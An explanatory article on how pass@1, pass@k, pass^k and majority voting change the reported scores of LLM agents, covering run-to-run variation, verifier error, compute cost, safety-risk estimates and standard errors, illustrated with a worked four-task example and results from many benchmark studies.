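# How pass@1, pass@k and majority voting change the reported scores of LLM agents

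## What repeated runs of an agent record

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task in several steps. At each step it uses software to take an action, such as reading a file, running a command or writing to a user, and then uses the result to choose its next action. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check for success, and usually publish the result as one percentage. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the percentage depends on how many attempts the evaluators made and how they combined them. Common choices are pass@1 (the average success rate of a single attempt), pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and majority voting, which scores the answer that most attempts agree on.

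### Agents, tasks and graders

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, describe a coding agent as a language model inside a harness, the program that controls what the model can read, which tools it may use and when it stops. Some writers call the harness a "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

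The harness affects some models' scores more than others'. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday assistant tasks. Averaged over models, the harnesses' scores were within about 2.5 percentage points of one another. But GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in the Pi harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. "The same agent" therefore has to mean the same model in the same harness with the same settings.

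A task consists of a starting situation, an instruction and a criterion of success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, includes a task in which a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop's rules permit either the return or the exchange, but not both, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the graded result; other authors write "trial", "rollout" or "attempt". The grader is the benchmark's own check of success, which the agent cannot consult while it works. In this task, the grader is a short program, and the conversation can go many ways. When it ends, the program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state (bottle returned, nothing else changed) and searches the agent's messages for the two sums of money the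 customer needed to hear.

A run's recorded result shows only whether it met the grader's criteria. One ShellBench task is to find a restaurant that every guest at a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that determine the budget and the timing. Across all models and harnesses, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. In 331 attempts, they failed solely because they didn't name the required files. Those attempts scored zero, the same as an attempt that recommended a restaurant that was closed that night. The harness also affected how often agents failed this way. With the model GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness failed solely for not naming the files, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

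### Why identical runs end differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A second run can draw a different token, which then affects everything the model writes afterwards.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same task, which was to change how a class in Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. The runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

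Random sampling cannot have caused that split, since both runs used temperature 0, a setting at which the software is supposed to take the most probable token every time. The serving system, which runs the model for its users, can also cause variation. It processes requests in batches, and as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can be enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. A company that hosts a model may also change its software or routing during an evaluation, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out. Some providers also returned rate-limit errors or incomplete answers when Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared providers of the same open models. Epoch AI deliberately scored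 errors that persisted after retries as failures for that comparison, and the affected providers' scores dropped.

Tools and the environment also add variation. A website may respond slowly, a search service may reject a request, or a program may run out of memory. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer. This rule is defensible, but it means a slow connection can turn a success into a failure. In version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the maintainers instead gave every task a flat eight-hour limit and recalibrated processor and memory allowances. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in the previous version.

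Some benchmarks use a second language model to play the user. In τ-bench, the database responds identically to identical commands, so the variation comes from the wording that the agent and the simulated customer produce. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across seven such models. One simulated customer volunteered a name and phone number at the start of the conversation, although the agent was supposed to ask for them. Jain and Sandhu ran each task once per simulated user, so their range reflects the change of user, with some run-to-run noise, and doesn't measure how much a single simulated user varies between runs.

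A grader that is itself a language model can also vary. In a pilot experiment, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had one model judge the same stored pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. All ten verdicts agreed on 80% of the 50 prompts, and the average rate of flipped verdicts was 6.4%, although the overall winner never changed. Automatic scoring can vary far less. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they re-ran a finished program from scratch, its score changed by at most about 0.0002 in the cases they checked. Fresh runs of the same agent typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, about fifty times as much, so nearly all the variation in that experiment arose before grading.

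### A table of tasks by runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent succeeds, which path it takes and what the attempt costs, all of which can differ between runs. It uses "outcome consistency" for the first, the only one that affects the scores discussed here. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business web applications with partial credit between 0 and 1, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which looks more like the result of a recurring obstacle than bad luck.

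The per-task success rate is the probability that a fresh run succeeds on a given task, with the agent and its settings held fixed. Evaluators cannot observe this rate directly, so they estimate it from recorded successes and failures. If they run N tasks m times each, the results form a table with N rows and m columns, and the number of successes in row i, divided by m, estimates the success rate on task i. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 500 tasks ten times for each configuration they tested, while Koc and colleagues ran each of 100 tasks three times for every combination of model, harness and effort level.

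A made-up table of four tasks and ten runs is small enough to check by hand. A 1 means the run passed the grader, and a 0 means it failed.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Run 7 | Run 8 | Run 9 | Run 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
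| Task 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-run score | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | |

The information about the agent is in the rows. A row of ten successes does not prove that the success rate is exactly 1, and a row of ten failures does not prove that it is 0, but both are worth checking. Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat a task as saturated when all the latest models they consider solve it five times out of five, and they removed two such tasks from version 4.0. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model never passes a task in many trials, the task is most likely broken.

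The columns are more arbitrary than the rows. If the runs are independent, the third run of Task 2 has no connection to the third run of Task 3, and shuffling the entries within a row could change the single-run scores without changing any row total. Suppose the true success rates were 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. A team that ran each task once would score 75% with probability 0.28 (both middle tasks succeed), 25% with probability 0.18 (both fail) and 50% otherwise. It could never score the agent's actual average of 52.5%. Scores vary less on benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs.

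### One table, several scores

Each of the following scores comes from the same forty runs.

| Score | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run score | The share of tasks the agent solves when it runs each task once | 25%, 50% or 75% |
| pass@1 | The expected share of tasks the agent solves in one attempt | 52.5% |
| pass@k | The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks | 75% for k = 10 |
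| pass^k | The probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks | 25% for k = 10 |
| maj@k | The accuracy of the most frequent answer among k runs | 50% or 75% for k = 10 |
| Majority of passes | The share of tasks on which more than half of the runs pass the grader | 50% |

The agent succeeded in 21 of 40 runs, so its pass@1 is 52.5%. It solved three of the four tasks at least once in ten runs, so its pass@10 is 75%. It solved only Task 1 in all ten runs, so its pass^10 is 25%. When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1.

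The majority-vote score has two possible values because maj@k depends on which answers the agent gave, and a 0 in the table records only that an answer was wrong. The vote is correct on Tasks 1 and 2 in any case, since the correct answer has at least seven of the ten votes, and it is wrong on Task 4. The score therefore depends on Task 3, which has four correct answers and six wrong ones. If the six wrong runs all gave the same answer, that answer wins by six votes to four and the benchmark score is 50%. If they split into groups of three, two and one, the correct answer wins with four votes and the score is 75%. Requiring a majority of passes gives 50% in both cases, because this rule counts only grades and Task 3 passed four of its ten runs.

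Evaluation software makes it easy to switch between these numbers. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation package Inspect, lists "reducers" that collapse the repeated runs of a task into one value. The default is the mean, which leads to pass@1. Others give pass@k, pass^k or the best score of any run, and a user can request several at once. The reducer named "mode" differs from majority voting over answers because it takes the most common score. On pass/fail grades, it would mark Task 3 as failed however the wrong answers were distributed.

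One score does not determine the others. If the four tasks had produced 5, 5, 5 and 6 successes, pass@1 would still be 52.5%, but pass@10 would be 100% and pass^10 would be zero. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical agents that both reach 73% accuracy. One consistently solves some tasks and fails others, while the other's results on the same task vary from trial to trial.

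All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. They mislead when someone labels one as another or compares two different ones. Bjarnason and colleagues report that most papers on agents compute "pass@1" from a single run per task. In the example, a team that made only run 2 would report a pass@1 of 75%, although the agent's average over ten runs is 52.5%. A chart comparing this agent's pass@10 with a rival's pass@1 would show this agent 22.5 points ahead even if the two agents were identical.

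## Choosing a score that matches how the agent will be used

An online shop that lets an agent handle refunds needs every refund to be correct, while a programmer who can run a test suite on every attempt needs only one attempt to pass. The same agent may be good enough for the programmer but not for the shop, so evaluators have to know how people will use it before they pick a score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to automated model tests from an international network of government AI institutes, suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The network also wants evaluators to state how they combined the runs.

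| How people use the agent | Score that fits | What the score assumes |
|---|---|---|
| It makes one attempt, and nobody checks the result before it takes effect | pass@1 | The benchmark's tasks resemble the user's |
| It retries until a check accepts a result | pass@k | The check is available in use and rarely accepts a wrong result |
| It handles the same request again and again and must succeed every time | pass^k | k is close to the number of repeats that matter |
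| It makes k attempts at every request and returns the most common answer | maj@k | Software can compare the answers, and someone pays for all k attempts |

### Retrying with a check, and without one

A customer service agent often gets only one attempt, and nobody checks it. Yao and colleagues left out agents that reflect on a failure and start over, because a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer. Anthropic also considers pass@1 the score that usually matters in coding, where people mostly want the first try to work.

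Pass@k became standard for code generation, where unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) can identify a working solution. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a task. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A user gets that 92% if their software can test each result and return the first correct one. Without such a test, the five results still probably include a correct one, but the user can't tell which it is, and picking one at random works 40% of the time, the same as running the agent once. The benchmark's grader identifies correct results during the evaluation, but it isn't available when the agent is in use, so users can't achieve the pass@k score unless they have a verifier, meaning a check they can run themselves.

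*Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) illustrates the problem with a twenty-sided die. If success means rolling one particular number, the die has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, but it succeeds on only 5% of rolls. Brooker, an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, accepts pass@k when tasks are simple, the evaluator is reliable and no human is in the loop.

Reliable evaluators are uncommon. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, separate proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs, from unit tests and LLM judges, which sometimes accept wrong results. A verifier that rejects a correct result costs the user another attempt. A verifier that accepts a wrong one ends the search, and the user receives the wrong result. Let p be the agent's success rate and f the share of wrong results that the verifier accepts,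 and assume that it accepts every correct one. Each attempt ends the search correctly with probability p and wrongly with probability (1 − p)f. Unlimited retries therefore give a correct result with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose an agent solves a task on 40% of attempts (p = 0.4) and retries until a checker accepts its answer. If the checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), the success rate can't exceed 87%, however many attempts the user allows. Five attempts reach 83%, compared with 92% for a checker that makes no mistakes. With p = 0.1 and the same checker, the ceiling is 53%.

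Stroebl and colleagues measured how often wrong solutions pass the unit tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem with each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then checked the accepted solutions against a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those accepted. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The researchers then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong accepted solution a penalty between 0 and 8. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute they used. For a weak model and a large penalty, it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model.

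*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the finding it seems to contradict, because a stronger model also produces fewer wrong outputs. If a strong model is right on 40% of attempts (p = 0.4) and 10% of its wrong outputs pass (f = 0.1), 13% of its accepted results are wrong. If a weak model is right on 10% of attempts and only 5% of its wrong outputs pass, 31% of its accepted results are wrong. Adding LLM judges doesn't reliably help, since judges that miss the same errors can make a wrong answer more likely to get through. Because the share of wrong outputs that pass depends on the model, a team that relies on retries should remeasure its verifier's error rate whenever it changes the model.

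Retrying also makes sense only when failed attempts do no damage. A programmer can throw away a bad patch, but once an agent refunds the wrong card, the shop has already sent the money.

Majority voting doesn't need a verifier, but software must be able to compare the answers. This is often difficult with agents, since two correct patches for the same bug may have almost no lines in common. Stroebl and colleagues list this among the limits of majority voting, along with its tendency to lower accuracy on hard tasks. Where voting is possible, maj@k is the right score for a product that runs the agent k times per request. If customers will run the agent only once, maj@k measures a different and more expensive product than the one they will use.

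### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts, for customer service in 2024. They saw pass@k as a measure of discovery, suited to tasks where more computing helps find a solution, and wanted to measure the consistency of agents that handle the same kind of request many times. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded on 61.2% of attempts at the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% of attempts at the 50 airline tasks. Its chance of solving a retail task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

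These figures are old, but they help show what pass^k measures. If GPT-4o had succeeded at the same 61.2% rate on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was much higher because it solved some tasks nearly every time and was erratic on others. The 2% is also the chance that eight customers with randomly chosen retail tasks would all get what they needed. Pass^8 measures success on all eight repeats of one task, so it overstates how often an agent would satisfy eight customers who want different things.

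Newer agents still solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten, so it both succeeded and failed on roughly two tasks in five. In a separate comparison over three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from a pass@1 of 70.2% to a pass^3 of 61.2%, GPT-5 from 57.6% to 45.4%, and Kimi 2.5 from 50.8% to 35.7%.

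Part of that gap comes from vague task instructions. Rewriting them to state what the grader would check raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. An agent that interprets a vague request in two reasonable ways across runs will look unreliable if the grader accepts only one. Real requests are vague too, so the original figure still has some meaning, but it combines the agent's inconsistency with ambiguity in the benchmark.

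Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, with eight runs per task. A run passes only if it meets every criterion that the accountants wrote for the task, 13.7 on average. The four models with the highest average share of criteria met had these results:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
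| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

A different model leads each column, but 160 tasks are too few to make much of that. GPT-5.6 Sol leads on pass^8 by about four tasks to three, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Scores are low in every column partly because the developers kept the hardest material from a larger pool. The differences between columns are harder to attribute to sample size or task selection. To benefit from Muse Spark's 21.5%, a firm would have to check up to eight attempts per task, and it would still find nothing usable for most tasks.

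*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It excluded the other 24 airline tasks, in which earlier reviewers had found errors. Those errors also make GPT-4o's 2024 airline score hard to interpret. The researchers computed outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The value for a task is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Outcome consistency remained low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A broader reliability index, which also covers robustness to disturbances and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

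An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so the measure is not a substitute for pass^k. In the four-task example, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, outcome consistency is 0.55, and nearly half of that comes from the task the agent never solved. The measure is useful for deciding in advance which jobs to give the agent, but a customer waiting for a refund would care more about pass^k.

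Longer tasks may make this worse, though the evidence is thinner. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks in two harnesses. Average partial credit on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while on document processing it barely changed (0.74 to 0.71). A fall in average credit doesn't establish that runs of the same task disagree more. *Beyond pass@1* also reports GPT-4o's 25% on τ-bench as "pass@8", which cannot be right, because the chance of at least one success in eight runs is never lower than the chance of success in one.

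How much consistency an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work before it is used. The reliability study contrasts coding assistants, whose output a person reviews, with customer-service bots, whose output is final. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may work well as an assistant but be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### What the extra attempts cost

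Retries and votes raise accuracy by using more compute. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. If a team publishes only accuracy, readers can't tell whether its agent rose on a leaderboard because of a better idea or because it used more compute.

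To test this, Kapoor and colleagues built three simple agents for HumanEval. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times at temperature 0 and stops when the code passes the example tests printed with the problem. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature in later attempts. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the tests fail. The example tests are a legitimate verifier because a user would have them too, and a separate set of tests decides the final score. The researchers compared these baselines with three published agents: LDB, which debugs its code; Reflexion, which writes down why an attempt failed before trying again; and LATS, which searches through alternative solutions. They ran each agent five times.

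| Agent | Mean accuracy | Mean cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-4, debugging with GPT-3.5) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| LDB (GPT-4 throughout) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best version of LDB at less than half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. The cheaper version of LDB held up reasonably well, so the results don't count against every elaborate design. But they weaken the claim that planning or reflection caused the gains, since none of the papers Kapoor and colleagues knew of had compared its agent with plain retrying. HumanEval was also an easy test by then, with GPT-4 solving about 90% of the problems on its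 first attempt, and the researchers left open whether the elaborate methods would help on harder programming work.

A fair comparison gives both agents the same budget or publishes each agent's cost beside its score. Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring cost in dollars for someone choosing a product. They see reasons to avoid dollars in research on models, because prices fall and some developers get better rates than others.

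The budget can also change which model scores highest. Benchek and colleagues repeated their accounting test with spending limits between $1 and $50 per task. At $1, Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% of the criteria and Claude Fable 5 met 11.8%. At $50, Fable led by less than four points and cost $32.36 per run, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark.

Clearer instructions can help an agent more than extra attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry up to five times after a failure, without telling them what had gone wrong, and GPT-5's average success rate on OSWorld rose from 57.6% to 64.5%. With clearer instructions, it reached 68.1% in one attempt. Kimi 2.5, however, gained more from retries than from clearer instructions. Both methods used the benchmark's grading, which isn't available on an office worker's computer.

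### Safety evaluations

Suppose an agent does something unsafe in 2% of its runs. If runs are independent, the chance that 50 runs are all safe is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%, so the chance of at least one unsafe run is about 64%. Evaluators can report this risk with either pass@50 or pass^50. If they count an unsafe run as a "success", pass@1 is 2% and pass@50 is about 64%. If they count a safe run as a success, pass@1 is 98% and pass^50 is about 36%.

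Pass@k suits estimates of misuse risk. Someone who wants an agent to help with an attack can ask again after a refusal or a failed attempt, so pass@1 understates the risk. Evaluators should set k to the number of tries that person could make before running out of money or losing the account. Pass@k also assumes that the person can tell which attempt succeeded. This is true of a program meant to break into a server, because the attacker can see at once whether it worked. But someone who wants dangerous technical advice may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and in that case pass@k overstates the danger.

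The second version suits an agent that ordinary people use many times and that must never do something like delete a customer's records. Even though nobody is retrying on purpose, the chance of at least one such failure grows with every run. A short test is weak evidence that the agent is safe, because an agent with a 2% unsafe rate gets through five runs without incident about 90% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. An average unsafe rate of 2% across 50 tasks can arise in different ways. If every task has a 2% rate, the figures above apply to each of them. If instead one task is always unsafe and the other 49 never are, repeating a randomly chosen task 50 times has only a 2% chance of revealing a problem. Yet a service that handles all 50 kinds of request is certain to cause harm, and a misuser who finds the unsafe task succeeds on the first try. Evaluators need per-task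 results to tell these situations apart.

People deploying an agent also need to know how bad each failure was. The reliability study leaves safety out of its overall index because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would have an excellent average. In its τ-bench runs, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare. A single violation rate would count a miscalculated refund the same as a leak of personal data.

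### The case for pass@1 as the common default

Agents are used in too many ways for a benchmark to publish the ideal score for each reader, but there are good reasons to put pass@1 first. It has no k for a developer to choose after seeing the results, and it makes no assumption about a verifier. Even Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, kept the average success rate as their main score for comparing agents.

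Pass@1 also separates agents better when there are few runs. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) compared ways of ranking models in simulations and on four mathematics competitions, and reports that rankings by average success rate stabilized with far fewer samples than rankings by pass@k. This is indirect evidence about agents, because the tests used mathematics problems. Pass^k has a related problem on hard tasks. In the accounting results, five of the nine models scored exactly zero on pass^8, although their pass@1 ranged from 0.2% to 4.1%.

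The objection to pass@1 is that it leaves out what a shop or a safety team most needs to know. Reporting a second score alongside pass@1 addresses this better than replacing it as the default. Evaluators who have run each task several times can add pass^k for a service, or pass@k for a product with a verifier. If they also publish the number of successes on each task, readers can calculate the score that fits their own use.

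## Estimating pass@1 from repeated runs

To estimate pass@1, evaluators work out the share of successful runs on each task and then average those shares over the benchmark. If task i has cᵢ successes in m runs and there are N tasks, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / m).

In the four-task example, dividing all 21 successes by all 40 runs gives the same 52.5%, but only because every task has ten runs. If five runs of Task 4 crashed and the evaluators discarded them, dividing successes by the remaining runs would give 21/35, or 60%, because Task 4, which the agent never solves, would count half as much as each of the other tasks. Averaging the tasks' success rates would still give 52.5%.

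One run per task also gives an unbiased estimate, which means it is right on average, though any one score may be well off. In the four-task example, a single run can score only 75%, 50% or 25%, but the average of these scores, weighted by their probabilities, is 52.5%. Averaging ten runs of the benchmark therefore gives the same expected score as running it once, but the result is usually closer to the true pass@1. Single-run scores here have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 16.8 points. Averaging m independent runs divides that by √m, so a ten-run average has a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

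### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. A score can then miss the agent's average over the whole pool for two reasons: the agent was lucky or unlucky in these runs, or the benchmark happened to contain easy or hard tasks. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over tasks, where p is the per-task success rate, and let B be the variance of p between tasks. Then

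variance from the runs alone = W / (N × m)

variance from the runs and the choice of tasks = B / N + W / (N × m).

The square root of either variance is a standard error, and the estimate falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. Adding runs shrinks only the terms that contain m. W is largest when the agent succeeds on half its attempts at every task, and zero when, on each task, it always succeeds or always fails.

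The first formula is enough for a developer checking whether a new version does better on a fixed test suite, but predicting performance on other tasks requires the second. Even the second formula is optimistic, because benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample of the work users will bring.

Many evaluators use a third formula, the binomial standard error, which is √(s(1 − s)/N) for a score s on N tasks. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to solve every task. For a single run, s(1 − s) is approximately B + W, so the formula includes both kinds of luck and overstates the variation between runs. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but the agent's ten single-run scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves the same 172 tasks and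 always fails the other 328 would score 34.4% on every run, and the formula would still give 2.1 points.

Squaring the two figures shows that variation between runs accounts for about half of the 34.4% agent's total variance. The other half comes from the choice of tasks, and more runs would not reduce it. Ten runs reduce the standard error for new tasks from 2.1 points to 1.6, and infinitely many would reduce it to 1.5.

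Both errors can be calculated from a table of results. To estimate W, evaluators compute p(1 − p) from each task's observed share of successes, multiply by m/(m − 1) to correct for the small number of runs, and average over tasks. For the standard error on new tasks, Miller divides the standard deviation of the per-task shares by √N, which covers both kinds of luck. In the four-task example, the first error is 5.6 points and the second is 21. Ten runs per task are enough to estimate the agent's performance on these four tasks fairly well, but four tasks are too few to show much about its performance on others.

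A common mistake is to pool all the runs and treat them as independent tests. With ten runs of 500 tasks, the binomial formula for 5,000 results gives the 34.4% agent a standard error of 0.7 points, but the correct value is 0.5 for the fixed benchmark and 1.6 for new tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same problem on 99 programming exercises, with 16 models and five runs per exercise. At the median, pooled intervals were about twice the correct width for the fixed set and about half the correct width for new exercises. With intervals suited to new exercises, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

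Mustahsan and colleagues include the pooled formula in their recommendations, although they warn against pooling elsewhere in the same paper. For GPT-4o on the easiest level of GAIA, with 53 questions and 64 runs of each, the formula would give an interval of about 21% to 24%. They report an interval of 14% to 31%, which matches Miller's method.

Tasks can also come in groups, such as several bugs from the same software project, and an agent that does well on one may do well on the rest. Miller accounts for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the correlation within groups to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

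### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest direct measurement of run-to-run variation in agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub and grades the fixes with unit tests. They tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses. The researchers wrote the first, a minimal harness called nano-agent, so that no model could have trained on it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE's developers had used it in training. Each model and harness pair ran at two temperatures, which made twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted each of the 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

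The table gives the results at the temperatures that the models' developers recommend, beside the spread that the binomial formula would predict.

| Model | Harness | pass@1 | Observed standard deviation of single-run scores | Binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 2.1 points |
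| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

Scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Overall, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. If a paper reports a gain of two or three points from one run of each agent, the gain may be due to chance.

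Larger differences don't have this problem. Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, and one run in each would have been enough to show the difference.

The study covers one benchmark and three models, none of which came close to solving every task. Scores close to 100% have less room to vary between runs. For an agent that scores 95% on 500 tasks, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 1.0 points, and the true run-to-run standard deviation can't be larger than that if tasks succeed or fail independently within a run.

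Scores on smaller benchmarks vary much more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one agent on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use that an LLM judge grades. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, compared with 4.7 from the binomial formula. The excess may be chance, or something such as an unavailable tool may have affected many tasks in the same run. Part of the spread comes from the judge, which writes new grading criteria each time.

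*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) separately measured how much the judge contributes to score variation on a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools. Across three complete reruns, the standard deviations were 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge graded the same stored runs three times, they were 0.95 and 0.79. Three repeats are too few for a precise comparison, but here regrading changed the score about as much as rerunning the agent did. Evaluators who grade each run only once can't separate the variation caused by the judge from the variation caused by the agent.

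### Thirty-question tests

Repeated runs on mathematics competitions, though these are not agent tasks, show how much scores can vary on very small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models with 20 random seeds each on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and a set of 500 problems. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points on AIME and by 2.5 points on AMC. The researchers report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because 30 independent problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, the gains that several papers had claimed from further training of one small model fell within the variation of the original model's scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend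 at least ten runs on tests of this size.

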